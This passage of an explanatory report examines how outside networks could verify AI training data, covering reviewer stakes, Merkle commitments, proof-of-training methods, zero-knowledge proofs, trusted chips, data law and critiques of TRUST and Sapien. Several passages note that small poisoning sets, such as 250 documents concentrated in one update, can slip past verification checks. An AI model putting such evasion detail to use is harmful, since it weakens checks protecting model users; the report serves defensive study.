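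Better detection therefore makes the required stake much smaller. If experts recheck a random 10 per cent of items and recognise every false vote, *d* is 10 per cent. If they recognise only half, *d* falls to 5 per cent and the stake must exceed $950.

The relevant gain is the verdict's value to the attacker, which may be unrelated to the reviewer's fee. Suppose a supplier would gain $10,000 from getting one item accepted and controls three accounts on its panel. If the network has a 10 per cent chance of detecting all three false votes together, each account needs a stake of more than $30,000, which few honest people could afford.

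Mistaken penalties also discourage honest reviewers. If the network wrongly takes a $450 stake after 1 per cent of honest votes, an honest reviewer loses an average of $4.50 per vote, nine times her 50-cent fee. To keep the expected loss below the fee, the network must wrongly punish fewer than one honest vote in 900, and individual verdicts are far too uncertain to meet that standard. It would be better to take stakes only for faults the network can prove, such as selling an account or disclosing a vote that does not match its hash, and to ensure that a mistaken verdict costs a reviewer no more than a bonus.

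### Penalties for being right

Taking money from every reviewer who votes against the majority punishes those who notice what others miss. A network's designers may be tempted to do this when they have no trusted answers and treat the majority verdict as correct instead.

Imagine a pharmacist on a panel of five who knows that a medical answer is dangerous. Her four colleagues follow a misleading guideline, and each has only a 30 per cent chance of rejecting the answer. If she votes to reject it, at least two of them must do the same for her to be in the majority. The probability of that is

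1 − 0.7⁴ − 4(0.3)(0.7³) = 0.348

If she honestly votes to reject the answer, she therefore loses her stake 65 per cent of the time. If she votes to accept it, she loses her stake only when at least three colleagues reject it, which happens 8 per cent of the time. With a stake of $10, an honest vote costs her an average of $6.52 and a false one 84 cents. Larger panels make this worse, and on a panel of fifteen she would lose her stake 91 per cent of the time by voting honestly.

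Commit-reveal voting does not help, because she can predict the majority without seeing any votes. She will probably leave the network or learn to vote as she expects the others to. In both cases the network loses the reviewer most likely to catch the error, and recorded agreement rises. Peer prediction can have the same effect, because it also rewards her for matching colleagues who share a mistake.

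One remedy is to let a dissenter send an item to independent experts. She could deposit $10, which she would lose if the experts rejected her objection. If they upheld it, she would get the deposit back and a $10 reward. An appeal is then worthwhile only if she is more than 50 per cent sure of winning. With a 95 per cent chance of success, the pharmacist would gain $9 on average. Someone who appealed against every accepted item, when at most one in ten was bad, would lose an average of at least $8 per appeal. However, the experts would have to judge the answer by the medical evidence rather than the guideline.

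## Proving that the reviewed data is what the model was trained on

Even a faultless review covers only the data that reviewers saw. A developer could show the network one dataset and train on another, or add unreviewed items after passing the review. The network therefore needs proof that the items its reviewers read came from a particular full dataset, and that the finished model was trained on that dataset. The first is easy to prove with cryptography. The second is much harder, although the methods have improved since 2023.

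### From the sample to the dataset

The developer begins by fixing the dataset. One hash commitment to the whole file would do this, but anyone who wanted to check a single item would then need all the others to recompute the hash. A *Merkle tree* avoids the problem. The developer hashes each item separately, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the *root*, remains. With four items, and H standing for the hash function, the tree looks like this:

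```
              root = H(h12, h34)
              /                \
     h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
       /        \           /        \
      h1        h2         h3        h4
      |         |          |         |
    item 1    item 2     item 3    item 4
```

To prove that item 3 belongs to the dataset, the developer gives the reviewer the item, h4 and h12. She hashes the item to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If her result matches the published root, item 3 was in the dataset, in third position. She learns nothing about the other items, provided the developer added a long random number to each before hashing it. In a tree of 10 million items, each proof needs only 24 extra hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

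The review then proceeds as follows:

1. The developer publishes the root and the number of items.
2. Several organisations jointly generate a random number, as they would to draw a panel, and it determines which positions in the tree to review.
3. The developer hands over the items in those positions, and reviewers check each one against the root.
4. The panels vote, and the network publishes their verdicts together with the root. The next section describes how one design, TRUST, records votes.

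The random number has to be drawn after the developer has committed to the root. A developer who knew the number earlier could place bad items in positions that would not be sampled. Calculating the sample from the root itself would avoid a joint draw, but it is nearly as unsafe. If 1 per cent of a dataset's items are bad, a sample of 299 misses them all 5 per cent of the time. The developer could keep changing one of its own random numbers, which changes the root and therefore the sample, and would find a clean sample after about 20 attempts on average.

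A developer may also refuse to hand over an item, perhaps for privacy reasons. The network should count that item as bad, or the developer could withhold the items that would fail.

These steps prevent the developer from choosing which committed items the reviewers see, but the developer still decides what goes into the tree. It can train on its worst items but leave them out of the tree, or pad the tree with harmless items that it never uses. Suppose a dataset has a million items, 1 per cent of them bad, and the developer adds nine million clean ones. Prevalence falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance that a perfect review of 299 items finds a bad one falls from 95 per cent to 26 per cent. The network therefore needs evidence that the developer trained the model on all the committed items and nothing else.

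### Testing the developer's training record

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named this problem *proof-of-training-data*. In its approach, the developer gives a verifier the dataset, the training code and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) saved during training. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did so routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers together. The paper therefore combines several tests that need less computing.

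One method ties the training run to the dataset. The developer hashes every item, combines the hashes with a number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a *seed*. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the items. Changing one character in one item produces a completely different order, so the developer cannot search afterwards for a harmless dataset that would have led to the same model. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed with a Merkle tree, which would link it directly to the dataset that reviewers sampled.

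Another test relies on the model's memory. A language model predicts text it has just read a little better than text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier calculates

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen items − loss on *d*

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model read *d*. If there is no jump, the developer may have skipped the item or invented the checkpoint. This is a good defence against padding. In the experiments, a related test could tell a model that had skipped 5 per cent of the data between two checkpoints from one that had read everything.

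The memory test cannot expose secret additions, because the verifier does not know which items to test. Instead, the verifier looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints and retrains the model over the suspicious stretch to see whether the result matches. Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million parameters (weights). They secretly added computer code to one of 18 stretches, and retraining revealed it. The code made up 5 per cent of that stretch, or about 25 million *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads. If an attacker's 250 documents had 1,000 tokens each, they would total a hundredth of that amount.

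Choi and colleagues accept that their tests miss small additions to the training data, including those that plant a hidden trigger in the model. The tests also do not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces that data during training. A developer could use the tests to show which preference pairs trained its reward model, but not how the chatbot then learned from the reward model's scores.

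### Recording the training as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) collects evidence during the training run. Its software records every update to the model, with a hash of the data used and fingerprints of the model before and after. Each record depends on the one before it, so nobody can edit a record without breaking the chain. The software picks 1 per cent of updates at random, repeats them and compares the results.

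Copying all the weights at every update would be slow and take far more storage, so the software combines them into a fingerprint, a much smaller set of numbers, using random directions that it chose in advance. Anyone who wants to alter the model without changing its fingerprint has to alter many weights at once. Liu and Sharma attacked their own fingerprint by training a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently while keeping the fingerprint the same, and the check detected every attempt they report.

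The random repeats are less likely to catch undeclared items when an attacker concentrates them in a few updates. If a developer adds undeclared items to *k* updates, the chance that the software repeats at least one of those updates is 1 − 0.99^*k*. This is 92 per cent for 250 documents spread over 250 updates, but only 1 per cent if all 250 are in one update. In the experiments, the system caught nearly all additions large enough to poison a model, but those additions were spread evenly through the run. A model might not learn what the attacker intends from a single update, though a network should not count on that.

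The records can also help to show that a developer did not use certain data, a problem that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved. A verifier can search the records for the hashes of a particular passage, but the search would miss a paraphrase because its hashes are different.

The weakest part of the system is probably the program that signs the records. It runs on the developer's own computers, and its makers have scrambled its code to hide how it works. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it, but a developer with full control of the machine and a strong motive would have plenty of time to try. Their formal design uses a cryptographic proof instead, but they chose the scrambled program for speed.

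### Proofs that keep the data secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, but doesn't reveal the inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to training. The developer commits to its dataset, and public randomness then sets the order of the items. For each batch of items, the developer proves that the weights changed exactly as the training rules require. Finally, it commits to the finished weights.

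This is the strongest of the guarantees, because every change to the model must follow from the committed items, so the developer cannot train on even one extra document. However, the run may start from a public model that somebody else trained, and the proof does not cover that model's training data.

Once the training proof exists, an auditor can ask for any calculation on the hidden data and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. For example, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compared 1,020 flower photographs with a copyright holder's image to check that none was too similar. The audit cost $108.

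Generating a proof of the training itself is extremely slow. The researchers needed between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, to prove one training step on one image for MobileNet v2, an image classifier small enough to run on a phone. Even at the fastest speed, one machine would need 18 months to prove a single pass through a million images.

They also warn that their method does not protect against poisoned data, since a proof of training on bad items is still valid, so reviewers are needed to catch those items. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly calls it "hollow" to verify training without credible claims about the data.

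Proofs for larger models have so far covered narrower claims. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* judged zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters. By October, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, had produced proofs for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model in 131 seconds. The proofs are this fast because they leave out the training process. They show what score a committed model reaches on texts that an auditor chooses, which helps test the model but cannot establish what data it was trained on.

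A developer could also prove what one model was trained on and then offer the public a different model. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses this by linking an individual answer to an approved dataset without revealing the dataset or the model's weights. A network could use such proofs to check that the chatbot people use is the one whose training data its reviewers examined.

### Relying on the chip

A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a computer chip that protects a program from interference, even by the machine's owner. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and outsiders can check the signature. If the program hashes the dataset, trains the model and hashes the finished weights, the signature links those weights to the dataset and the training run.

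Many of these protected areas are on a computer's main processor, but developers train large models on graphics processors (GPUs), which are much faster at this work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that full-scale training inside a protected main processor is often impractical. In its design, ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculation, and the protected processor repeats a random part of it as a check. Newer hardware can protect the GPUs too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia's chips encrypt the connections between processors and release the keys only after checking the signatures.

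Outsiders must then trust the manufacturer, because every signature depends on its keys. A leaked key or a design flaw would defeat the check for every developer who used that chip. Nvidia also builds AI models, so a network that reviewed Nvidia's data would rely on the company it was checking.

The software methods differ in scale and cost:

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What outsiders must trust |
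|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the training record (2023) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the original computation, plus any retraining | A verifier who sees the data, code and weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (2024) | MobileNet v2 | From $282 per training run | Standard cryptography |
| Live record with random repeats (2026) | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A scrambled program on the developer's computers |
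| Zero-knowledge proof of a score (2026) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered | Standard cryptography, plus other evidence about the training data |

The leading developers' models are far larger than any of these, but a network may not need a proof of the whole training run. It would mostly review demonstrations and preference rankings, which developers use late in training and which are tiny compared with an archive of web pages. A developer could commit to the model as it stood before that stage and prove only the training from then on. The proof would not cover anything the model had already learned.

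### What reviewers are allowed to see

Zero-knowledge proofs can hide data from the computer that checks the proofs, but a human reviewer has to read the items. Developers will want to limit what she sees, and each limit affects her judgement differently. Suppose the person asking about ibuprofen in the earlier example also gave a name, an age of 71 and a history of kidney disease.

*Redaction* removes the sensitive parts. The reviewer doesn't need the user's name. Deleting the age and the illness protects the user better but also hides the main reasons ibuprofen could be dangerous, so the reviewer might accept the answer that simply says yes. Redaction also changes the text, so it no longer matches its hash. The developer can solve this by giving each part of an item its own place in the Merkle tree and withholding only the sensitive parts. The reviewer can then see how much is missing and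 refuse to judge the item if it is too much.

*Splitting* gives each reviewer a different piece, so nobody sees the whole item. It removes the most context. If one reviewer sees only a question and another sees only the answer "yes", neither can judge whether the answer is right. Splitting also makes faults in long documents harder to detect. Suppose the network cuts each document into five equal pieces, and the fault is a contradiction between two passages in random places. Both passages fall in the same piece only one time in five. This reduces a sensitivity of 0.7 to 0.14, and raises the sample needed to detect a prevalence of 1 per cent from 427 documents to 2,139.

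In a *secure room*, the reviewer reads the whole item on a computer with no outside connection and takes away only her memory of it. She can't consult search engines or colleagues there. Huang's specialists did badly without evidence to weigh, so the room should have a good reference library. Secure rooms also exclude people who live far away, and whoever runs a room can shut reviewers out, so several organisations should run their own.

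Careful redaction is probably the best compromise for most items. Secure rooms suit the few items that make no sense without their private details. Splitting is hard to justify for anything a reviewer must understand as a whole.

Some harms, such as the slight bias towards flattery described in the first section, appear only across many items. A reviewer who reads 40 random items out of a million is unlikely to notice them, even if she sees each item in full, and confidentiality rules may bar her from comparing findings with colleagues.

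The network could ask the developer to count something across the whole committed dataset, such as how often the preferred answer agrees with the user or how many documents contain a certain phrase, and to prove that the count is correct. This can help only if someone thinks of the right thing to count. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes earlier proposals to certify statistical properties of training data without revealing the examples.

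### What the law requires

All these methods need the developer's cooperation. The European Union, California and China have each made rules about training data, but none of the rules described here gives an outside review network the right to see the data.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act governs how providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, collect, label and clean their data. The data must be representative and as free of errors as possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For systems built into regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

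The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary describes the sources, so it may help reviewers decide what to ask about, but they cannot use it to check individual items. Public authorities can demand the training data of high-risk systems where their work requires it, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment expands the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. A network might gain access to data by working for such an authority, but it would then depend on that authority.

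California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI available to the state's residents and requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). An illustrator could learn from this summary where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

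The developer xAI is challenging the law on constitutional grounds. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that a federal court refused to suspend it while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force for now.

China has the most detailed rules on how people should check data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It divides the work among people who label, review, settle disputes and supervise. Everyone must pass a test after training, and nobody may review a task they labelled. Checkers who took no part in a batch draw random samples from it, and the organiser must record who corrected what and when. People must work in a controlled area or on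 secured devices.

The standard is strictest about *safety* items, which teach a model to respond acceptably to risky requests. At least one reviewer must approve each of them, and if more than 5 per cent fail the check, the organiser must discard the batch. How well this limit works depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If they catch 70 per cent of bad items and reject no good ones, a batch in which 7 per cent of the safety items are bad has a failure rate of 4.9 per cent and passes. About 2 per cent of the safety items would then be bad items the reviewers missed.

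Some requirements in the final text are weaker than those in the draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The draft barred anyone from holding two roles in the same task, while the final text separates only labelling from reviewing. The recommended share of safety items fell from 30 per cent of fine-tuning annotations to 3 per cent of all annotations. The final text also omits the draft's clauses on anonymising sensitive personal information and on limiting people to the data for their own tasks. Translators of the draft at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, note that it counts censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety, so reviewers could follow the process perfectly and still enforce political guidelines.

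The standard is voluntary. *GB/T 45674-2025*, a catalogue entry from a company that sells translations of standards, lists it as "recommended". A companion standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also separates labelling from reviewing. It supports the registration of AI services, which may give the rule more weight in practice. CSET is unsure how enforceable the companion's stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

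Neither standard makes the review decentralised. The person who labels an item and the person who reviews it can work for the same organiser, which writes the rules, assigns the tasks and keeps the records. Outside assessors may use the annotation standard as a reference, but they can see the data only if the organiser or its client lets them.

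## Complete designs that use stakes and recorded votes

China's standard divides the work among several roles but leaves one organiser in charge. Other designs are meant to replace the organiser with software. Reviewers put up deposits, a program assigns items, counts votes and pays the reviewers, and a *blockchain* stores the record. A blockchain is a list of entries with identical copies on many computers, so no single operator can secretly rewrite it. Programs that run on it, called *smart contracts*, can hold deposits and release them by fixed rules. The deposits are usually in *tokens*, units of digital money that a project issues and people can trade.

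TRUST, from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Arizona State University and Columbia University, is a detailed example. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) presented it as a way to audit the step-by-step reasoning that some language models write before answering. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) added other uses, including data annotation.

TRUST splits a piece of reasoning into small parts and sends each to one of three kinds of reviewer. Computer programs check arithmetic and code, language models check ordinary steps, and human experts judge the hardest 5 to 10 per cent. Panel members vote "pass" or "fail" by commit-reveal, and a part passes if its supporters hold at least 66 per cent of the panel's stake. The blockchain stores the vote hashes, the verdicts, a list of who reviewed what, and a Merkle root for the whole text. The text itself is encrypted and stored elsewhere,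 and each reviewer receives keys only for her own part and the parts it directly depends on.

### An annotation task in TRUST

Suppose a developer sends the two ibuprofen answers to TRUST for ranking. The task would pass through four stages:

1. **Request.** The developer deposits tokens and states the task, the expertise required, the quality standard and the pay. The task joins a shared queue.
2. **Annotation.** Human experts claim tasks that suit them. Three to five people label each item by commit-reveal.
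3. **Verification.** Language models check the labels for consistency, and gold questions test the annotators. The system also measures how often the annotators agree and flags items with low agreement for review.
4. **Settlement.** The blockchain records a certificate for each label that meets the standard. Annotators earn more for higher quality scores, and those with low scores lose part of their stake.

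The quality score adds up four things: agreement with other annotators, accuracy on gold questions, consistency with the annotator's own past work, and expertise. Huang and colleagues do not give the weights, which matter because annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. A group who always picked the longer answer would get full marks for agreement and probably for consistency, so only the gold questions would count against them.

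The annotation stage also lacks the protection of random panel selection, which TRUST uses when it audits reasoning. People choose their own tasks, so three colluders could form a majority of a five-person panel. The design does not specify who writes the gold questions. Disputes go to human experts, the same tier that labelled the item.

None of the experiments tests this use of TRUST. They concern models' reasoning and, in the 2026 paper, software agents that carry out tasks. The paper estimates that a human check costs $1 to $10, so five labels for one ranked pair would cost $5 to $50.

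### The Safety-Profitability theorem

TRUST's main mathematical result, the *Safety-Profitability theorem*, is that over a fixed period, sound reasoning will rarely fail the audit, honest reviewers will almost certainly make money, and malicious reviewers will almost certainly lose money.

For the first promise, each part of a text carries a weight, and the text passes if the parts that pass have enough weight between them. Let μ be the expected total for a sound text, *W* the pass mark, σ² the variance of the total, and *N* the expected number of texts in the period. The theorem states that if

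μ − *W* ≥ √(½σ² ln(*N*/ε))

then the chance that even one sound text fails is at most ε. It sets no limit on how many faulty texts pass, which matters more in a data review.

The proof also misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum can stray from its average, by using the variance where the inequality requires the sum of the squared weights. For a text with a single part of weight 1 that passes 99 per cent of the time, and a pass mark of 0.69, the theorem would put the chance of failure at about one in 80 million, when it is actually one in 100.

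The other two promises depend on the pay rule. A reviewer earns a reward if her vote agrees with the consensus. If it doesn't, she may lose part of her stake, and this becomes more likely as her reputation falls. Huang and colleagues give an example with a reward of 6, a penalty of 8 and a 50 per cent chance of the penalty at the lowest reputation. An honest reviewer who is wrong 30 per cent of the time then averages

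0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0

per vote. A malicious reviewer, who always votes wrongly, averages −0.5 × 8, or −4.0. Over 1,440 votes, they put the honest reviewer's chance of failing to make a profit below 10⁻⁸⁸.

The example first set the minimum chance of a penalty at 20 per cent, but the theorem's conditions require at least 33 per cent. The 2026 paper notes this and raises the figure to 35 per cent, although an earlier page still uses 20 per cent.

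### Why TRUST's human panels reject good work

The 2026 paper also works out how well a panel of five people would do. Honest members are wrong 30 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of members are adversaries who always vote wrongly, and four of the five votes must be correct. A randomly chosen member is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, so the chance of at least four correct votes is

5(0.63⁴)(0.37) + 0.63⁵ = 0.39

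Huang and colleagues print 0.847 for the same calculation, but their formula implies that the panel would approve only 39 per cent of good items. The panel would be much better at rejecting bad items, because a bad item needs four mistaken votes to pass, which would happen only 6.6 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of a dataset's items were bad, fewer than 2 per cent of the accepted items would be bad. But the developer would lose 61 per cent of its good items, which is hard to justify if it has paid up to $50 to check each one.

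Adding reviewers helps at first. A panel of 15 needs ten correct votes and approves 50 per cent of good items. It does better than a panel of five because the smaller panel needs four correct votes, which is 80 per cent. But the average share of correct votes is only 63 per cent, below TRUST's threshold of 66 per cent, so very large panels almost always fail to approve good items. A panel of 101 approves about 28 per cent of good items, and a panel of 1,001 approves fewer than 3 per cent.

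Both papers claim that TRUST works with up to 30 per cent malicious participants. At that level, the expected share of correct votes on a human panel falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A five-person panel would approve 18 per cent of good items, and even a simple majority would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

The computer and AI reviewers make the overall result look far better. The paper assumes that programs never make mistakes, language models are wrong 5 per cent of the time, and neither is ever malicious. On those assumptions, a panel of five language models approves 98 per cent of good parts. Suppose programs check 65 per cent of a text's parts, language models 28 per cent and people 7 per cent, and all parts have equal weight. A sound text would then earn 95 per cent of the available weight on average, against a recommended pass mark of 55 to 75 per cent. The text would still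 earn 92 per cent if every human panel gave the wrong verdict.

The human panels therefore hardly affect the total, although they judge the most difficult parts. Another of TRUST's rules gives them more influence, because it requires every part on the main chain of reasoning to pass. If two of those parts went to human panels, at most 15 per cent of sound texts would pass on the first attempt.

The automated reviewers would help less with annotation, since no program can calculate whether a warning about ibuprofen is needless. The assumption that AI reviewers are never malicious is also doubtful, because the participants who run the models could alter the answers. Language models also don't make independent errors, as Kohli showed with nine judges. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using models from different families, but their theorem still assumes independence.

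The calculations above give each panel member one vote, but the smart contract weights votes by stake. A member with 35 per cent of the panel's stake could therefore block every item, because the others would hold only 65 per cent. A larger stake also raises a reviewer's chance of selection, which gives wealthier reviewers a further advantage.

### When "correct" means "agrees with the others"

The theorem's profit figures assume that the consensus is always right. Under that assumption, honest reviewers lose money only through their own mistakes, and malicious reviewers are always in the minority. But in TRUST's example, each of a reviewer's four colleagues is right only 63 per cent of the time, so the consensus is often wrong.

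The table gives the average pay per vote, recalculated for a dataset with 90 per cent good items and the same reward and penalty. TRUST does not specify whether "consensus" means the majority or the verdict under the two-thirds rule, so the table shows both.

| Reviewer's behaviour | TRUST's figure | Paid for matching the majority | Paid for matching the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 70% of the time | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
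| Always votes wrongly | −4.0 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Accepts everything | Not given | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Rejects everything | Not given | 1.1 | 4.6 |

A malicious reviewer makes a profit whether pay depends on matching the majority or the final verdict. When she votes wrongly, she still matches the majority if at least two of her four colleagues are also wrong, which happens 47 per cent of the time. If pay depends on the verdict, she earns more than an honest reviewer. An item fails unless four of the five reviewers accept it, so "reject" is the safer vote under this rule, and a reviewer who rejects everything earns twice as much as an honest one.

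Gold questions could catch all three kinds of cheat. Huang and colleagues suggest planting errors at three levels of difficulty, because approval rates should vary with difficulty for a careful reviewer but not for one who approves everything. The test is sensible, but it depends on an answer key, and whoever writes the key regains much of the power that the consensus was meant to spread.

The theorem also assumes that a malicious reviewer votes wrongly every time, although an attacker would probably be more selective. Suppose a reviewer votes honestly on 99 items and takes a bribe on the hundredth. By TRUST's figures, the honest votes earn her about 297, while the dishonest one costs her an average of 4 at most and lowers her reputation by a tenth. The penalty is too small to deter her if the bribe is worth more than a few ordinary votes. The 2026 paper lists reputation, secret voting and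 random assignment as defences against such attackers, but its theorem does not cover them.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 200 examples of model reasoning that came with a correct judgement for each step. Huang and colleagues compared TRUST with single language models and with ordinary voting among models. They simulated corruption by reversing a share of the votes.

| Votes reversed | TRUST's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy | TRUST's lead, in points |
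|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.7% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 70.2% | 66.8% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
| 15% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 2.0 |

The paper's text claims that TRUST's lead widens as corruption increases, but the lead nearly halves. At the highest level of corruption, TRUST's results varied by 3.8 points between runs, compared with 1.1 for majority voting, so its two-point lead there is weak evidence. Reversing a fixed share of votes is milder than collusion, since colluders would concentrate their false votes on the items that mattered to them.

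The 2026 paper describes the same result as an increase in reliability "from 45% to 72.4%". The closest figure to 45 per cent in the 2025 results is 45.6 per cent, the score of a voting rule that required all the models to agree. TRUST scored less than five points higher than the best single model, which scored 67.7 per cent.

A second experiment tested whether models favour their own reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, approved its own work 44 percentage points more often than that of a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. It was also the most accurate reviewer, at 60.9 per cent, compared with 34.1 per cent for TRUST and 30.5 per cent for the best ordinary voting rule. The paper treats the 44-point difference as bias and credits TRUST with removing it. Some of the difference may be good judgement, because the larger model's reasoning was probably better. Either way, a developer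 would have little reason to choose TRUST over a much more accurate reviewer.

In the only experiment with people, 15 doctoral students in computer science checked solutions to ten school-level mathematics problems. TRUST combined their judgements with those of programs and language models. It scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.77 for people working without TRUST. Its confidence estimates were also more realistic. The 2026 paper repeats these scores but gives the number of participants as 30.

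The test used only ten problems, so a few different verdicts could account for the gap. School mathematics also suits TRUST unusually well, since programs can check much of it and the answers are beyond dispute. The more useful finding is that TRUST's score fell to 0.40 when the researchers cut the solutions at random or into fixed lengths instead of following the steps of the argument. This supports the earlier doubts about splitting confidential items among reviewers.

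### Sapien's commercial version

Sapien, which sells data labelling and review, has come closer than TRUST to using such a system on customers' data. Its design has changed a good deal, in ways that show which parts were hard to run as a business.

The first version, described in Sapien's *Proof of Quality*, required workers to lock up the company's own tokens before taking on complex tasks. A person with a higher reputation then checked the work. For instance, "Masters" checked "Experts", who checked ordinary contributors. Only critical tasks might get more than one reviewer, so one reviewer's mistake could decide the result for most items. A worker could lose up to 25 per cent of her stake for repeated poor work and all of it for fraud.

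The system also favoured wealthier people, because it paid more for the same task to those who locked up more tokens for longer. Someone who locked up 2,500 tokens for a year earned 1.5 times the normal rate, while someone who locked up 250 tokens for a month earned 1.004 times the normal rate. Anyone who withdrew early lost 20 per cent of their stake.

Rowan Stone, Sapien's chief executive, described a new version early this year in *Proof of Quality* (Stone, 2026). He says that Sapien had handled 195 million tasks in over two years, by the company's own count. Reputation scores had failed, he writes, because a dishonest worker could build up a good score, use it for one valuable false judgement and disappear. He adds that using more internal reviewers was slow and expensive, and still proved nothing to outsiders.

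In the new version, several reviewers deposit tokens and vote by commit-reveal. Those who agree with the consensus earn money, and the others lose part of their stake. According to Sapien's *Proof-of-Quality*, data stays in the customer's own storage, and only a record of the verdict goes on the blockchain. Reviewers may judge a type of work, such as medical labelling, only after doing it successfully. This makes false identities slower to build, although people could still sell qualified accounts.

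Stone argues that commit-reveal makes agreement independent, but it only stops reviewers from copying votes they can see. He also uses consensus to measure quality, so his approach has the same weakness as TRUST when most reviewers make the same mistake.

Sapien had not decided how to stop large token holders from controlling panels, and Stone lists four options. The first is a cap on each reviewer's share of the votes. The second, *quadratic weighting*, gives each extra token less influence than the last. Both can backfire if one person holds many accounts. For example, if votes equal the square root of the stake, 10,000 tokens in one account carry 100 votes, but the same tokens spread evenly over 100 accounts carry 1,000. The third is to choose panels by a lottery weighted by reputation, which would bring back the scores that Stone criticises. The fourth would give the panel to whoever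 staked the most, on the theory that a large stake shows confidence, though it may only show wealth.

Sapien first tried the new system on existing image labels from what it calls a high-stakes industry. Reviewers decided whether to keep each label. The company has not published how accurate the reviewers were.

By May 2026 Sapien no longer required a deposit on every project. Customers could choose how much assurance they wanted, and deposits applied only "where it adds value". The company moved from simple weekly tasks towards specialist work in fields such as security and medical imaging, and told members who had joined for daily earnings that the new system might not suit them. It also promotes panels of AI reviewers so that experts can concentrate on ambiguous or high-stakes cases. Customers can compare the AI reviewers' scores and reasoning.

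These changes suggest that customers wanted qualified reviewers and a record they could show to others, and cared less about deposits. This is reasonable, since a deposit deters cheating only when the network has a good chance of detecting it.

The customer also gained more control. It writes the standard for judging quality and chooses whether reviewers come from its own staff, one of Sapien's partners or another organisation. A developer could therefore write lenient guidelines, appoint its own employees and receive a permanent record of their approval. The record of votes would be accurate, but an outsider would also need to know who chose the reviewers to judge their approval.

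Tagger and Sahara AI also organise data labelling around their own tokens. Buyers should ask them the same questions: who chooses the items, who writes the guidelines, who selects the reviewers, and who can end the service.

### Appeals in a token-based court

Kleros, an online dispute service that launched in 2018, has a more developed way of handling mistaken panels. People deposit tokens to become jurors, and the system draws them at random, with larger deposits raising their chances. A case usually starts with three votes. Jurors who side with the final ruling share the fees, while the rest lose part of their deposits.

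The losing party can pay for an appeal. The first panel has three votes, and each appeal goes to a panel with twice as many votes as the last, plus one. If colluders hold 30 per cent of the tokens and every honest juror votes correctly, the colluders would control 22 per cent of panels with three votes, 13 per cent with seven, 5 per cent with fifteen and 1 per cent with thirty-one. Controlling one panel is therefore not enough to secure the final ruling if somebody is willing to appeal.

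The final ruling also determines which jurors from earlier rounds are paid. This helps a pharmacist who knows that a medical answer is dangerous. If she expects a later panel to see better evidence, she can disagree with the other jurors in her round and still expect to be paid. In TRUST and Sapien, her pay depends on agreeing with her fellow reviewers.

Appeals do not help when honest jurors share the same misconception, because a larger panel is even more likely to reach the same wrong answer. They are also expensive. Four rounds require 56 votes, which is far too many for a ranked pair worth a few dollars. A data network could reserve appeals for whole batches or for a disputed guideline, where one ruling would settle thousands of items.

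### A disputed vote and a large token holder

UMA, another token-based system, avoids most votes. It is an *oracle*, a service that supplies smart contracts with information about events in the outside world. Someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond. If nobody objects within a set period, often two hours, the answer stands. If somebody objects, UMA's token holders vote, and those with more tokens get more votes.

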